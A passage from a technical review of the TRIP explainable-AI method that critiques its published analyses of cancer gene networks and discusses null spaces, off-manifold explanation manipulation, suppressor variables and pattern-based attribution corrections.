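All the gene analyses use networks from *A Novel Network Profiling Analysis Reveals System Changes in Epithelial-Mesenchymal Transition* (Shimamura, Imoto and colleagues, 2011), estimated from gene activity in 762 cancer cell lines. In the epithelial–mesenchymal transition (EMT), epithelial cells, which sit tightly together in sheets, turn into mobile mesenchymal cells. This change helps a cancer spread. Shimamura and colleagues gave each cell line an EMT score, the first principal component of the activity of 50 genes associated with the transition. The score is low for epithelial cells and high for mesenchymal ones.

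A cell line has only one activity level per gene, which is far too little to estimate a network. Shimamura and colleagues therefore borrowed data from the other lines. To build the network for a line with score m, they regressed each target on the regulators across the cell lines, giving line i the weight

exp(−(mᵢ − m)²/b)

where mᵢ is its own score and b sets how quickly the weight falls. A penalty set many of the coefficients to zero, and the remaining ones are the edges. Before applying TRIP, Maruhashi and colleagues also removed all edges with an absolute weight below 0.3. This left an average of 2,118 edges per network, or about one in 11,000 of those possible.

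### Predicting a score from networks built with it

TRIP's task was to predict a cell line's EMT score from its network. By the formula above, a cell line's network depends on that line only through its score, so two lines with the same score get the same network, even if one comes from the brain and the other from the colon. The 762 networks therefore lie along a single curve, with positions set by the score, and predicting the score means finding a network's position on it.

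Cross-validation does not remove the problem, because when Maruhashi and colleagues left out a cell line to test the model, they had already used its score to estimate its network. One could measure the effect by shuffling the scores among the cell lines, re-estimating the networks and training TRIP to predict the shuffled scores. The new networks would still change gradually along the shuffled score, because lines with similar shuffled scores would share most of their weighted data. None of the TRIP studies of these networks describes such a control.

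The comparison with other axes is more informative, because both methods had the same networks. Tucker decomposition, a counterpart of PCA for tables, chooses axes on both sides without using the score. Neural networks trained on its axes had much larger errors than TRIP, even when TRIP had no hidden layer. Learning the axes together with the prediction therefore helped find the position on the curve, but those axes may not correspond to biological mechanisms.

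### Two axes per side

In their 2020 analysis, Maruhashi and colleagues used two target axes and two regulator axes, with one hidden layer and λ = 0.01. A two-by-two matrix can't be drawn as one point in a plane, so they made two plots. They fitted a single surrogate to all the cell lines. For each plot, they used the surrogate's slopes for one side (targets or regulators) to reduce U to two numbers for the other. These plots are inexact, unlike the plots for plain lists, because each shows two numbers while the neural network uses four. Two cell lines at the same point can therefore have different predictions.

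The predicted score had a correlation of 1.000 with the first target axis and 0.999 with the first regulator axis, but −0.002 and −0.040 with the second axes. Maruhashi and colleagues noticed that the second coordinate rises with the first at low values and falls at high values. They concluded that other mechanisms are involved in EMT, independent of the relationships on the first axis.

An arch like this is expected when networks lie on a curve. The axes were rotated to make the coordinates uncorrelated, but uncorrelated coordinates can still determine each other. If the scores are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the second coordinate is minus the square of the score, the correlation is exactly zero even though the score determines the second coordinate. The arch may still reflect real biology, such as edges that are strongest in cells halfway through the transition, but it adds no information about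 a cell line beyond that cell line's score.

The near-perfect correlation also weakens the case for a nonlinear model here. The first coordinate is a linear function of the network's edges, and in the 2020 analysis it reproduced the predictions almost exactly. However, Maruhashi and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the plots suggest no single linear direction explains the EMT score.

The arrows for the local coefficients pointed in two different directions, mixed throughout the data. Maruhashi and colleagues saw this as a sign of at least two groups of genes on each side, interacting in a complex way. The pattern may have a simpler explanation. As with the spirals, neighbours along a curve provide little information about the slope across it, so arrows in different directions can fit almost equally well, and alternating least squares may converge to either. The length of an arrow is also hard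 to interpret. An arrow in the target plot is the local g multiplied by the dot product of the local h and the h of the overall surrogate. It can therefore be short even where the prediction changes quickly, if the two sets of regulator slopes are nearly at right angles.

Maruhashi and colleagues named the ten genes with the largest loadings on each axis. The squared loadings on an axis sum to one, so adding the squares for these ten genes gives their share of the axis.

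| Axis | Largest loading | Share of the axis held by the ten listed genes |
|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 0.084 (C17orf39) | 4% |
| Target 2 | 0.025 (GTF2H3) | 0.5% |
| Regulator 1 | 0.128 (NCOR1) | 10% |
| Regulator 2 | 0.097 (DIP2A) | 2% |

The list omits genes that make up at least 90% of every axis. Maruhashi and colleagues therefore also ran the top 50 genes of each axis through an annotation database. This linked the axes to different tissues, such as platelets, thyroid and thymus for target axis 1, and ovary and eye for target axis 2. The loadings are the same for all cell lines, so neither the list nor the annotations explain the prediction for a particular cell line.

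### Fifty axes per side

Park, Maruhashi and colleagues (2020), in *Global gene network exploration based on explainable artificial intelligence approach*, applied TRIP to the same networks with 50 axes per side. They used the slopes of an overall surrogate to collapse the target side, leaving 50 numbers per cell line for the regulator side, and applied PCA to these numbers. The first component accounted for 56% of the variability and had a correlation of 0.997 with the EMT score. The first three together accounted for about 70%.

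The 56% is a share of the variability in those 50 numbers, not in the original networks. A dominant component that follows the score is unsurprising, because TRIP chose the subspace partly to predict the score and the surrogate's slopes give the most weight to whatever predicts it.

Park and colleagues suggest, based on the cell lines' tissues of origin, that components 2 and 3 may contain information beyond EMT. In their table, half of the leukaemia lines are among the 100 highest on component 2, though their text gives 83%. But the same table shows that only 1% of the leukaemia lines are among the 100 highest or 100 lowest on component 1, so nearly all of them have intermediate EMT scores. Colorectal lines are concentrated at the low end of component 1 and brain lines at the high end, and few of either are among the highest on component 2. Component 2 would show this pattern if it simply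 peaked at intermediate EMT scores.

Leukaemia may nevertheless have shaped that component. Its 109 cell lines supply much of the data for networks in the middle of the range. A breast cancer line with an intermediate score therefore gets a network estimated largely from leukaemia cells, and TRIP cannot distinguish the two.

The search for individual genes used TRIP only at the start:

1. Divide the cell lines into groups with high and low values of a component, taking the EMT score into account as well.
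2. Start from five regulators already known to drive EMT, and collect their targets and their targets' targets in each group.
3. For each gene, count the edges that occur in one group but not in the other.
4. Keep the ten genes with the largest counts.

The analysis found the five known regulators for all three components, and the other genes formed a list of 17 candidates. Steps 2 to 4 don't use the loadings or the local coefficients. For component 1, even the grouping hardly depended on TRIP, because dividing the cell lines by score alone would have given almost the same groups. The two groups had 380 and 379 cell lines, so only three of the 762 were on one side of the middle for the component and on the other side for the score.

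### Edge contributions in the 2026 version

The 2020 studies used the surrogate to find axes, draw arrows and form components, but they did not publish coefficients for single edges. Maruhashi and colleagues published such coefficients in 2026 for artificial causal graphs, which they also used to test whether TRIP recovers a known subspace. They give the contribution of each edge as CghᵀCᵀ and draw the result for four graphs, with positive contributions in red and negative ones in green. Graphs close together in the plot had similar high-contribution edges, while distant graphs did not. They take this to show that the learned mechanisms correspond to interpretable patterns in the graphs.

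CghᵀCᵀ is a matrix of coefficients in the terminology used here, because it does not include the edge weights. In 2020, g and h were indexed by sample because each sample had its own local fit, but in 2026 they are indexed only by mechanism and predicted quantity. The surrogate therefore appears to be fitted once for all the graphs. If so, CghᵀCᵀ is the same matrix for every graph and can't by itself explain why the four pictures differ.

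The differences could come from multiplying each coefficient by the edge's weight in the graph, or from drawing only the edges that the graph contains. The pictures would then show contributions under a single linear model, and two graphs with similar edges would get similar pictures whether or not the model had found a real mechanism. Maruhashi and colleagues may instead have fitted g and h separately for each graph and left out the index. They introduce the approximation with the words "for each sample", which fits this reading, but the formula that follows has no such index. Only separate fits would show how the effect of an edge changes from graph to graph.

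The 2026 gene analysis contains no edge contributions. Its gene list is identical to the one from 2020, so the new formula has not yet been used to explain an actual cell line's score.

### Rediscovery as evidence

The most ambitious claim about these studies is that TRIP found biology in old data before biologists knew it. Of the 17 candidates from the analysis with 50 axes, 12 have published support for a role in EMT or related processes, much of it from after 2011. In the review *Unraveling the Molecular Puzzle*, Park (2023) argues that the 2011 data already contained this knowledge but researchers lacked a method to extract it. Maruhashi and colleagues repeat the argument in 2026 but refer to the 2020 study for details.

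GRHL2 is the best example of a useful signal in the old networks. Park and colleagues found that this gene groups with ZEB1, a well-known driver of EMT, and laboratory studies from 2013 onwards showed that the two genes repress each other. But the grouping came from an ordinary PCA of how much each regulator's effect changes across the cell lines, a measure that Shimamura and colleagues defined in 2011.

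Shimamura and colleagues had already identified eight of the 17 candidates. They ranked possible regulators of E-cadherin, a protein that holds epithelial cells together, by this same measure. IRF6 came first, GRHL2 third, LSR fifth and OVOL2 eighth. Park marks these four as shared with the earlier analysis, but also cites them as examples of what had stayed hidden for lack of suitable methods. The other four, FOXF1, GLI3, MAFB and TGFB1I1, appear in another 2011 table, which lists regulators with published links to cell adhesion, migration or metastasis. IRF6 is also one of the 50 genes that define the EMT score.

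The search favoured genes connected to EMT because it covered only the targets of five known EMT regulators and those targets' own targets. Cancer researchers have studied EMT so intensively that many regulators chosen this way would probably have some supporting paper. The figure of 12 out of 17 is hard to judge without a count for comparable genes that the method did not select. The loadings also offer no independent support, because none of the 17 is among the 40 entries in the list from the model with two axes per side.

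A stronger test would fix the list of genes before examining them in the laboratory. Shimamura and colleagues did this in 2011 with KLF5, one of their new candidates. When they suppressed it in lung cancer cells, E-cadherin fell and the cells took on the shape typical of EMT. Park and colleagues report no such experiment for the five candidates without published support (AFF1, KANK2, MAFB, PCBD1 and ZNF91). They found that these genes had mostly very small effects on the 50 EMT genes, and suggest that the five may not be directly involved in EMT.

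## What a few fixed axes leave out

TRIP computes new local coefficients g for every sample, but the axes C stay the same. Since w = Cg, every explanation is a mix of the same few columns. In the worked example with axes (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the mapped-back coefficients are

w = (0.6g₁, 0.8g₁, g₂)

so features 1 and 2 always stand in the ratio 3 to 4. With the logit z₁² + 0.5z₂ − 1.5, their coefficients are 1.2 and 1.6 where z₁ = 1, 3.6 and 4.8 where z₁ = 3, and −1.2 and −1.6 where z₁ = −1. No sample can give feature 1 the larger coefficient of the two. Any two features with proportional loadings are tied together like this, however curved the network is.

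With two axes, the coefficients of any two features whose loadings are not proportional determine g, and g determines all the other coefficients. A list of 100 coefficients therefore gives only two independent pieces of information about the sample. For the same reason, the six measurements listed for each boundary in the Wine data are not six separate findings.

The loadings also put a ceiling on each coefficient. Let ℓⱼ be the length of row j of C, which holds feature j's loadings. Then

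|wⱼ| ≤ ℓⱼ‖g‖

and, because the axes are orthonormal, w is exactly as long as g. At least one of the d coefficients must be ‖g‖/√d or larger, so a feature with ℓⱼ below 1/√d can never have the largest coefficient. For 100 features that threshold is 0.1, while with two axes the root-mean-square value of ℓⱼ is 0.14. Rotating the axes changes the individual loadings but not ℓⱼ, so a user can list these ceilings once for the whole model. A very unusual feature value can still produce a large contribution from a small coefficient.

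Despite these omissions, the explanation is still accurate about the classifier. The gradient of h(Cᵀx) lies in the subspace, and a feature with near-zero loadings has little effect on the output. Such a feature may still be related to the class. Training may have left its loadings small because other features carry the same information, or because two axes were too few.

### Inputs with the same coordinates

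Adding a vector v to the input does not change the classifier's output if Cᵀv = 0. These vectors form the null space of Cᵀ. *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) shows that the null space of any linear layer with n inputs, m outputs and linearly independent rows has n − m dimensions, so this one has d − k. With 100 features and two axes, 98 independent directions have no effect on the output.

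The worked example has one such direction, (0.8, −0.6, 0). Moving five units along it leads from the input (1, 0.5, 2) to (5, −2.5, 2). Both inputs have coordinates (1, 2), a logit of 0.5 and coefficients (1.2, 1.6, 0.5). Their contributions from zero depend on whether one multiplies the coefficients by the recorded values x or by the projected input CCᵀx, the closest point to x in the subspace. The projected input is (0.6, 0.8, 2) in both cases.

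| | Input (1, 0.5, 2) | Input (5, −2.5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient times recorded value | 1.2, 0.8, 1.0 | 6, −4, 1 |
| Coefficient times projected value | 0.72, 1.28, 1.0 | 0.72, 1.28, 1.0 |
| Length of x − CCᵀx | 0.5 | 5.5 |

Each set of contributions sums to 3.0, because wᵀx and wᵀCCᵀx both equal gᵀz.

The recorded values correctly show how a particular entry affected the fitted score. If feature 2 of the second input went from −2.5 to zero and nothing else changed, the fitted score would rise by 4, as the table implies. But most of the 6 and the −4 comes from a movement that has no effect on the classifier. Grouping decisions by their contributions would put these two decisions far apart, although the classifier handled them identically.

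Projected values avoid that, but they can differ from the features' actual values. The lender's applicant was exactly average in years in the job, so that feature contributed 0 when the recorded value was used. Its projected value is 0.33, and with a coefficient of −0.3 the contribution becomes about −0.1. A letter telling this applicant that their time in the job had counted against them would be hard to defend. Recorded values are therefore better for a person asking about their own record, while projected values suit a developer who wants to know what the network responded to.

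Shapley values involve a similar choice. One can average over the unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones, or use their distribution in the data given the known ones. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application.

#### The residual as a warning sign

The part of the input that the projection drops, x − CCᵀx, is the residual. A large residual means the sample differs a lot from its projection in ways that cannot affect the prediction. If such samples were rare in training, nobody has checked whether the classifier is right about them. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) proposes a similar measure for detecting outliers in neural networks in general, flagging test samples with a large component in a layer's null space.

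The residual's length is only informative when compared with those of the training samples, because a few axes leave a sizeable residual for almost every sample. Even this comparison can miss unusual samples. In the spiral data, the squared residual from the true plane averages 1.97, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. A deviation of ten standard deviations along one of the small noise directions adds only about 1, which leaves the sample well within the normal range. Dividing the component along each leftover direction by that direction's standard deviation before squaring raises the average to 98 and the standard deviation to 14. The same deviation then adds about 100, so the sample stands out.

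A short residual doesn't guarantee a reliable explanation either, because a sample can lie far from all the others within the subspace. A low total weight for its neighbours in the local fit would indicate this.

### Would another training run give the same axes?

The axes can change with the random starting values, the training sample and λ. Two runs with axes C and C′ can be compared using the singular values of the k-by-k matrix CᵀC′, which are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. These values lie between 0 and 1, don't change when either set of axes is rotated within its subspace, and all equal 1 only if the subspaces are identical.

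Two runs can have a high score and still differ in a way that matters to the reader. Suppose a second run replaces (0.6, 0.8, 0) with (0.8, 0.6, 0) and keeps the other axis. The singular values are 1 and 0.96, for a sum of 1.96 out of 2, but the weights of features 1 and 2 are now in the ratio 4 to 3 instead of 3 to 4. If both features have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the old and new first coordinates have a correlation of 0.998. The two models would make nearly the same predictions but rank the two features in opposite orders. The reconstruction penalty is the same for both axes because they capture the same variance.

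In 2026, Maruhashi and colleagues used the sum of singular values to test whether TRIP recovers a known subspace. They generated causal graphs with 10 or 50 variables from two hidden mechanisms, each with two axes and three numerical indicators. They gave TRIP one indicator of the first mechanism. They used 100 graphs for training and 100 for evaluation, and ran ten trials with different random parameters. The similarity between the true and learned subspaces was highest near the values of β that gave the best predictions on the evaluation graphs.

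That result is useful because on real data one can measure prediction but not the distance to the truth. It is also close to a best case, because the graphs came from minimising an objective with the same two terms that TRIP minimises, TRIP's network had the same form as the one that generated the data, and the number of axes was known. The similarities appear only in a plot. A sum of 2 is a perfect match, but two random planes average about 0.7 with 10 variables and about 0.3 with 50.

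Within each trial, Maruhashi and colleagues kept the run with the lowest objective, and for the 2020 spiral plots they chose the best of ten trials. Selecting the best run is sensible, but it means the test shows little about how much results vary between random starts. Sample size probably matters too, as it did in Xu and Yu's simulations.

A user can check stability by retraining from several starts and on resampled data, then comparing w for the sample in question. Comparing w is more useful than comparing the axes because w is what the user reads. If two features swap places from run to run, the explanation should report them together.

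### Directions the data do not occupy

Correlated features are a mild case of a general problem. If the data do not vary in some direction, training cannot determine how the classifier responds to changes in that direction, but the gradient still includes that response.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) shows how someone could exploit this. In its example, a lender gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The lender adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Since 0.4 · income − taxes is zero for every applicant, the lender can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decisions. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, and an explanation based on them attributes the decision to the applicant's finances.

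They prove a general version for data on a manifold, a possibly curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are features. For any classifier and any chosen target, there is another classifier that agrees with the first everywhere on the manifold but has gradients close to the target. With suitably scaled gradients, the mean squared gap to the target is at most the dimension of the manifold divided by the number of features. In experiments on images, they retrained networks so that the explanations showed the number 42, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent.

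The proposed remedy is to project the explanation onto the tangent space, the directions in which one can move from the sample while staying on the manifold. In the loan example, this gives weights of about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes, for both the honest and the manipulated classifier. The projection exposes the reliance on gender, but it also gives taxes some weight, although the honest classifier did not use them.

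#### Is TRIP exposed to this?

TRIP's reconstruction penalty offers some protection, but how much depends on λ. Let u be an axis along the data, and let n be a direction at right angles to all the axes in which the data do not vary at all. Now tilt the axis by an angle θ, to cos θ · u + sin θ · n. For every sample the coordinate shrinks by the factor cos θ, and the network can undo this by multiplying it by 1/cos θ. All the predictions stay the same. But in a narrow fit, that axis's part of w changes from a multiple of u to the same multiple of

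u + tan θ · n

At a tilt of 45 degrees, the meaningless part is as large as the real part. A tilt of θ adds λv sin²θ to the objective, where v is the variance along u. With v = 1, a 45-degree tilt adds 0.005 when λ = 0.01, and 0.000005 when λ = 0.00001, the value used for Iris. With λ this small, a random start could leave such a tilt in place.

Manipulating the network h is harder, because the local fit uses its outputs only at real samples. Methods that generate artificial neighbours lack this protection. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) examines models that rely on a protected attribute for real loan and criminal-justice records but behave differently away from the data. Such models were designed to produce misleading SHAP and LIME explanations, and they also produced misleading scores on two common measures of explanation quality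 that are based on the model's sensitivity to input changes.

### Should explanations keep to the data?

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, go further than Anders and colleagues and propose that an attribution must lie along the data manifold to be meaningful. They score an attribution by dividing the length of its projection onto the manifold's tangent space by its full length. A random vector scores about √(k/d), where k is here the dimension of the manifold. They estimate the manifolds with autoencoders, networks that compress an input to a few numbers and rebuild it.

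One set of handwritten digits was generated so that the manifold was known exactly. The images had 1,024 pixels and the manifold had 10 dimensions, so a random vector would score 0.1. The gradient of an ordinary network scored 0.31 on average. Multiplying the gradient by the input raised this to 0.40, and adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, raised the gradient's score to 0.68. In a user study, participants compared the part of an attribution along the data with the part at right angles to it. They found the part along the data more structured in 580 of 600 comparisons and never chose the other part.

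Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that looking structured is a weak test of an explanation. A random vector from the tangent space also looks structured, though it has nothing to do with the classifier. On the same digits, they ranked pixels by how far each lay along the data, without using the classifier, and tested the ranking by removing the top pixels and retraining. This ranking did better than every explanation method they tried. The earlier version of their paper called attributions along the data "structured and explanatory". The shorter version, published under the same title (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2023), claims only that they are "perceptually-aligned".

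A classifier can predict well even when many of its gradients do not align with the tangent space. Bordt and colleagues construct a problem in which a classifier makes no errors, yet almost half its gradients lie in the tangent space and almost half are orthogonal to it. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) applies the same measure to gradients of the training loss and finds consistently low alignment in models trained in the standard way.

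The spirals show why low alignment need not be a fault. A point's class changes when it moves across the gap to the other spiral, not when it moves along its own. Projecting the gradient onto the tangent of the curve would therefore remove the part that separates the classes. TRIP's restriction is looser because it confines explanations to one flat plane that contains both spirals and the direction across the gap. In general, restricting explanations to the tangent space is safe when samples of different classes lie on one connected surface, but risky when each class lies on a separate surface.

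#### Later tests

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) supports the case for keeping to the data. It reports several failures of Shapley values computed from unrealistic inputs and offers two ways to avoid such inputs. Simpson, Costanza and colleagues (2025), in *Tangentially Aligned Integrated Gradients for User-Friendly Explanations*, apply the same idea to integrated gradients, choosing the baseline so that the attributions follow the data as closely as possible. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), such methods usually require a second model, of the data itself, which also needs checking.

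Kim, Lim and colleagues' results in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* (2026) suggest that staying near the data is not enough by itself. They compared attribution methods on three image datasets with three classifiers each. They scored each method by the classifier's average confidence as they added pixels, most important first, minus its average confidence as they removed pixels in the same order. Two older methods replace the straight path of integrated gradients with one through an autoencoder's compressed space, to keep it near real images. They scored below plain integrated gradients in 17 of 18 comparisons. Kim and colleagues' method, which also avoids regions where the classifier's output is steep, came first in eight of the nine settings.

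The quality of the data model was also a poor predictor of attribution quality. Of four autoencoders tested on one dataset and classifier, the one that reconstructed images most accurately gave the worst attributions. This is a reason for caution about TRIP, whose penalty also rewards accurate reconstruction, although linear axes for tabular data differ greatly from autoencoders for photographs.

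Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, question local explanations more fundamentally. They call an explanation informative if, once the prediction is known, it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the classifier could be. For differentiable functions in general, a gradient at one point isn't informative, because the function can take almost any value a short distance away. The gradient is informative if the function is known to have small gradients and little curvature, or if the explanation comes with a guarantee that it holds throughout a neighbourhood.

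Publishing TRIP's axes along with an explanation provides some of the missing information, because readers can use C to identify the d − k directions along which the output is constant for every input. But within the subspace, h can be as curved as any other network, so the coefficients for one sample still imply little about the next unless the user also reports how they change nearby. With two axes, the contour plot shows these changes for every sample at once.

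## Why a large coefficient may not mark an informative feature

The mapped-back coefficients w = Cg describe how the classifier responds to each feature. It is tempting to read a large coefficient as a sign that the feature is related to the class, but that can be wrong even when the classifier is perfect. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple example with two sensors:

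x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

Here s is the brain signal of interest and d is a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, that both sensors pick up. The best weights for recovering s are (1, −1), since x₁ − x₂ = s. The two weights are equal in magnitude, yet x₂ is unrelated to s. Contributions have the same problem. If s = 0.5 and d = 3, the contributions from zero are +3.5 and −3, and the disturbance accounts for 3 of the 3.5 and all of the −3.

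A feature like x₂ is called a suppressor variable. It has no link to the class by itself, but a model can use it to cancel noise in other features. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because blood pressure rises with age, a good model corrects for age by giving it a nonzero weight.

The suppressor can even get the largest weight. In another example from the 2013 paper, the means of two classes differ only in the first feature. This feature has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. LDA gives the second feature twice the weight of the first, and the resulting LDA score has a correlation of 0.92 with the label. Keeping only the top-ranked features would therefore not remove the suppressor. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence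 of Suppressor Variables* (2023) makes the same point about attribution scores in general. For a linear model, gradients, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients can all assign importance to suppressors.

### From coefficients to patterns

Haufe and colleagues' correction reverses the question. Instead of asking how the score depends on the features, it asks how the features vary with the score. Let the columns of W be one or more weight vectors, let ŝ = Wᵀx be the resulting scores, and let all variables have mean zero. Now write the features as

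x = Aŝ + ε

where the remainder ε is uncorrelated with the scores. Multiplying both sides by ŝᵀ and averaging gives ΣₓW = AΣₛ, where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features and Σₛ that of the scores. Hence

A = ΣₓWΣₛ⁻¹

Each column of A is a pattern. With a single score, entry j of the pattern is the slope from regressing feature j on the score, which is how much the feature rises on average when the score rises by one.

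In the two-sensor example, if s and d are independent with variance 1, then Σₓ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]. Multiplying Σₓ by the weights (1, −1) gives (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0). The score has variance 1, so the pattern is also (1, 0), with a zero for the suppressor.

A pattern cannot replace the coefficients in a sum of contributions, because the sum may no longer equal the score. For the sample (3.5, 3), the pattern (1, 0) gives a sum of 3.5, but the score is 0.5. Switching a length from metres to centimetres also has opposite effects on the two, multiplying the pattern entry by 100 and dividing the coefficient by 100.

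Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on simulated recordings from 64 sensors. The recordings were 10% signal, 60% disturbance and 30% other noise. Over 100 datasets, the weights of ordinary logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.44 with the true signal pattern. The average was 0.65 with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and 0.76 with a penalty on squared weights. Before the correction, all three sets of weights were large in a corner of the sensor grid that contained no signal, so the penalties had not solved the problem. After the correction, all three average correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99.

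The covariance of each sensor with the class label did just as well as the patterns, and it required no classifier. This is expected for LDA, whose weights are Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₂). The correction cancels the factor Σ⁻¹ and leaves a multiple of the difference between the class means, so an LDA pattern contains only what one could learn by examining each feature separately. A pattern is more useful for a nonlinear classifier, where the local score can differ from sample to sample.

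### Patterns in a learned subspace

Near one sample, TRIP's local surrogate is gᵀz plus a constant. Since z = Cᵀx, its covariance with the features is

Cov(x, gᵀCᵀx) = ΣₓCg

and dividing by the variance of the surrogate's output gives the pattern

a = ΣₓCg / (gᵀCᵀΣₓCg)

The denominator is a single number, so it does not affect how the features compare. The correction therefore amounts to replacing Cg with ΣₓCg.

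The pattern can lie outside the subspace, although the coefficients never do. Suppose the earlier example, with mapped-back coefficients (1.2, 1.6, 0.5), had a fourth feature with zero loadings, and therefore a coefficient of 0. If this feature has a correlation of 0.9 with the second, no other features are correlated, and all features have variance 1, the pattern ΣₓCg is (1.2, 1.6, 0.5, 1.44). The fourth feature now ranks second, although changing it would have no effect on the classifier. The loadings' upper limits on the coefficients do not apply to patterns. But with k axes and a fixed Σₓ, every pattern is a linear combination of the same k vectors, the columns of ΣₓC.

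The correction makes less difference when the axes are PCA axes, as they nearly are in TRIP when λ is large. Multiplying a PCA axis by Σₓ only scales it by the variance along that axis, so the pattern stays in the subspace.

TRIP's reconstruction penalty also discourages axes that use suppressors, but only weakly. In the two-sensor example, a single axis along (1, −1) leaves a variance of 2.5 unreconstructed, while the PCA axis leaves 0.38. At λ = 0.01, choosing the (1, −1) axis raises the penalty by only 0.02, which is small compared with the improvement in prediction it can bring. A much larger λ would push the axis away from the suppressor and reduce accuracy.

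### PatternLocal and its test case

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, which computes a pattern for a single decision in three steps.

1. Fit a linear surrogate with coefficients w near the sample, for example with LIME.
2. Weight the training samples by their closeness to that sample, and compute wᵀx for each.
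3. Regress each feature on wᵀx, using those weights.

With a penalty ρ on the squared entries, the result is

a = Cov(x, wᵀx) / (Var(wᵀx) + ρ)

where the covariance and variance are weighted. Gjølbye and colleagues use the surrogate's output instead of the true labels because the labels would describe the task rather than the classifier. They include the penalty for stability, but this version of it divides every entry by the same number, so it cannot change which features stand out. They also offer a version that can set entries to zero.

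Their test case has two signals and one disturbance, all independent and normally distributed:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The class is the sign of s₁s₂, and the best classifier uses the sign of

f(x) = (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃)

which equals s₁s₂. This f depends on three features only through two weighted sums, so it has exactly the form that TRIP assumes. One pair of orthonormal axes is (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, −2)/√6, and in those coordinates f is (z₁² − 3z₂²)/2.

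The gradient of f is

w = (x₂ + x₃, x₁ − x₃, x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃) = (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂)

The suppressor x₃ therefore has a non-zero coefficient unless the two signals are equal. At a sample with s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 2, the coefficients are (2, 1, −1), so x₃ appears to matter as much as x₂.

Gjølbye and colleagues prove that the pattern's entry for x₃ is zero. Every gradient lies in the plane of the two axes, which means that w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0. If v is the variance of d, the covariances of x₃ with the three features are v, −v and v. The covariance of x₃ with the surrogate is therefore v(w₁ − w₂ + w₃) = 0, and the full pattern is proportional to (w₁, w₂, 0).

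#### Does the proof hold for a narrow kernel?

The proof uses covariances from the whole dataset, but the method calls for covariances weighted towards the sample. The paper does not include the following check. Within a small enough neighbourhood, the density of the data is almost constant, so data weighted by a round kernel spread almost equally in all directions. Their covariance matrix is then nearly a multiple of the identity, and multiplying w by it does little more than rescale w. The pattern is therefore nearly proportional to the gradient and still includes the suppressor.

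For normally distributed data and the kernel exp(−‖x − x₀‖²/σ²) around a sample x₀, the weighted covariance matrix is exactly

(Σₓ⁻¹ + (2/σ²)I)⁻¹

which approaches (σ²/2)I as σ shrinks and Σₓ as it grows. With v = 1 and w = (2, 1, −1), the patterns are as follows, scaled to make the first entry 2.

| Kernel width σ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.01 | −0.99 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.13 | −0.77 |
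| 1 | 2 | 1.25 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.09 | −0.07 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 1 | 0 |

At σ = 1, where the kernel is about as wide as the signals' spread, the suppressor still has a quarter of the first feature's importance. Its importance falls almost to zero only when the kernel covers nearly all the data. In Gjølbye and colleagues' simulation with 2,500 samples, PatternLocal gave x₃ almost no importance, which is the result a wide kernel would produce.

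A wide kernel does no harm in this example because the features are related in the same way everywhere. In real data, a suppressor may cancel noise in one region and carry information in another, and a wide kernel would mix the two. The surrogate's kernel must stay narrow because the gradient of f averages to zero over the whole dataset. PatternLocal allows this because it sets the kernel widths for the surrogate and the pattern separately.

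#### Measuring distance in the subspace

TRIP's kernel avoids the problem in this example because it measures distance between coordinates instead of between full inputs. The two coordinates depend only on s₁ and s₂, so weighting samples by their coordinates leaves d independent of the surrogate's output, and the pattern entry for x₃ is exactly zero at any kernel width. The same argument works for any feature independent of the coordinates.

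The width still affects the other entries. For normally distributed data, a narrow kernel in the subspace gives a pattern proportional to

ΣₓC(CᵀΣₓC)⁻¹g

This vector describes how the features of typical samples change along the sample's arrow in the TRIP plot. At the sample with s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 2, a step along the arrow changes s₁ but not s₂, so the pattern is proportional to (1, 0, 0). With a very wide kernel, it is proportional to (2, 1, 0), as in the proof.

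This protection depends on having no spare axes. With three axes, the coordinates contain everything in x, including d, and the network has to cancel the noise itself. Distances between coordinates then equal distances between inputs, so the table above applies again. A classifier that cancels the noise imperfectly will also leave some of d in its coordinates. Gjølbye and colleagues' experiments do not include a TRIP model, so we don't yet know how often its axes exclude suppressors in practice.

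### Benchmarks with known answers

Testing whether an attribution method credits the wrong features requires data in which the right ones are known. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) introduces such a benchmark, with 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels in each dataset. The classifier has to recognise a T-like shape and an L-like shape, each made of four blocks, against a noisy background. The correct explanation is the set of pixels that make up the shapes.

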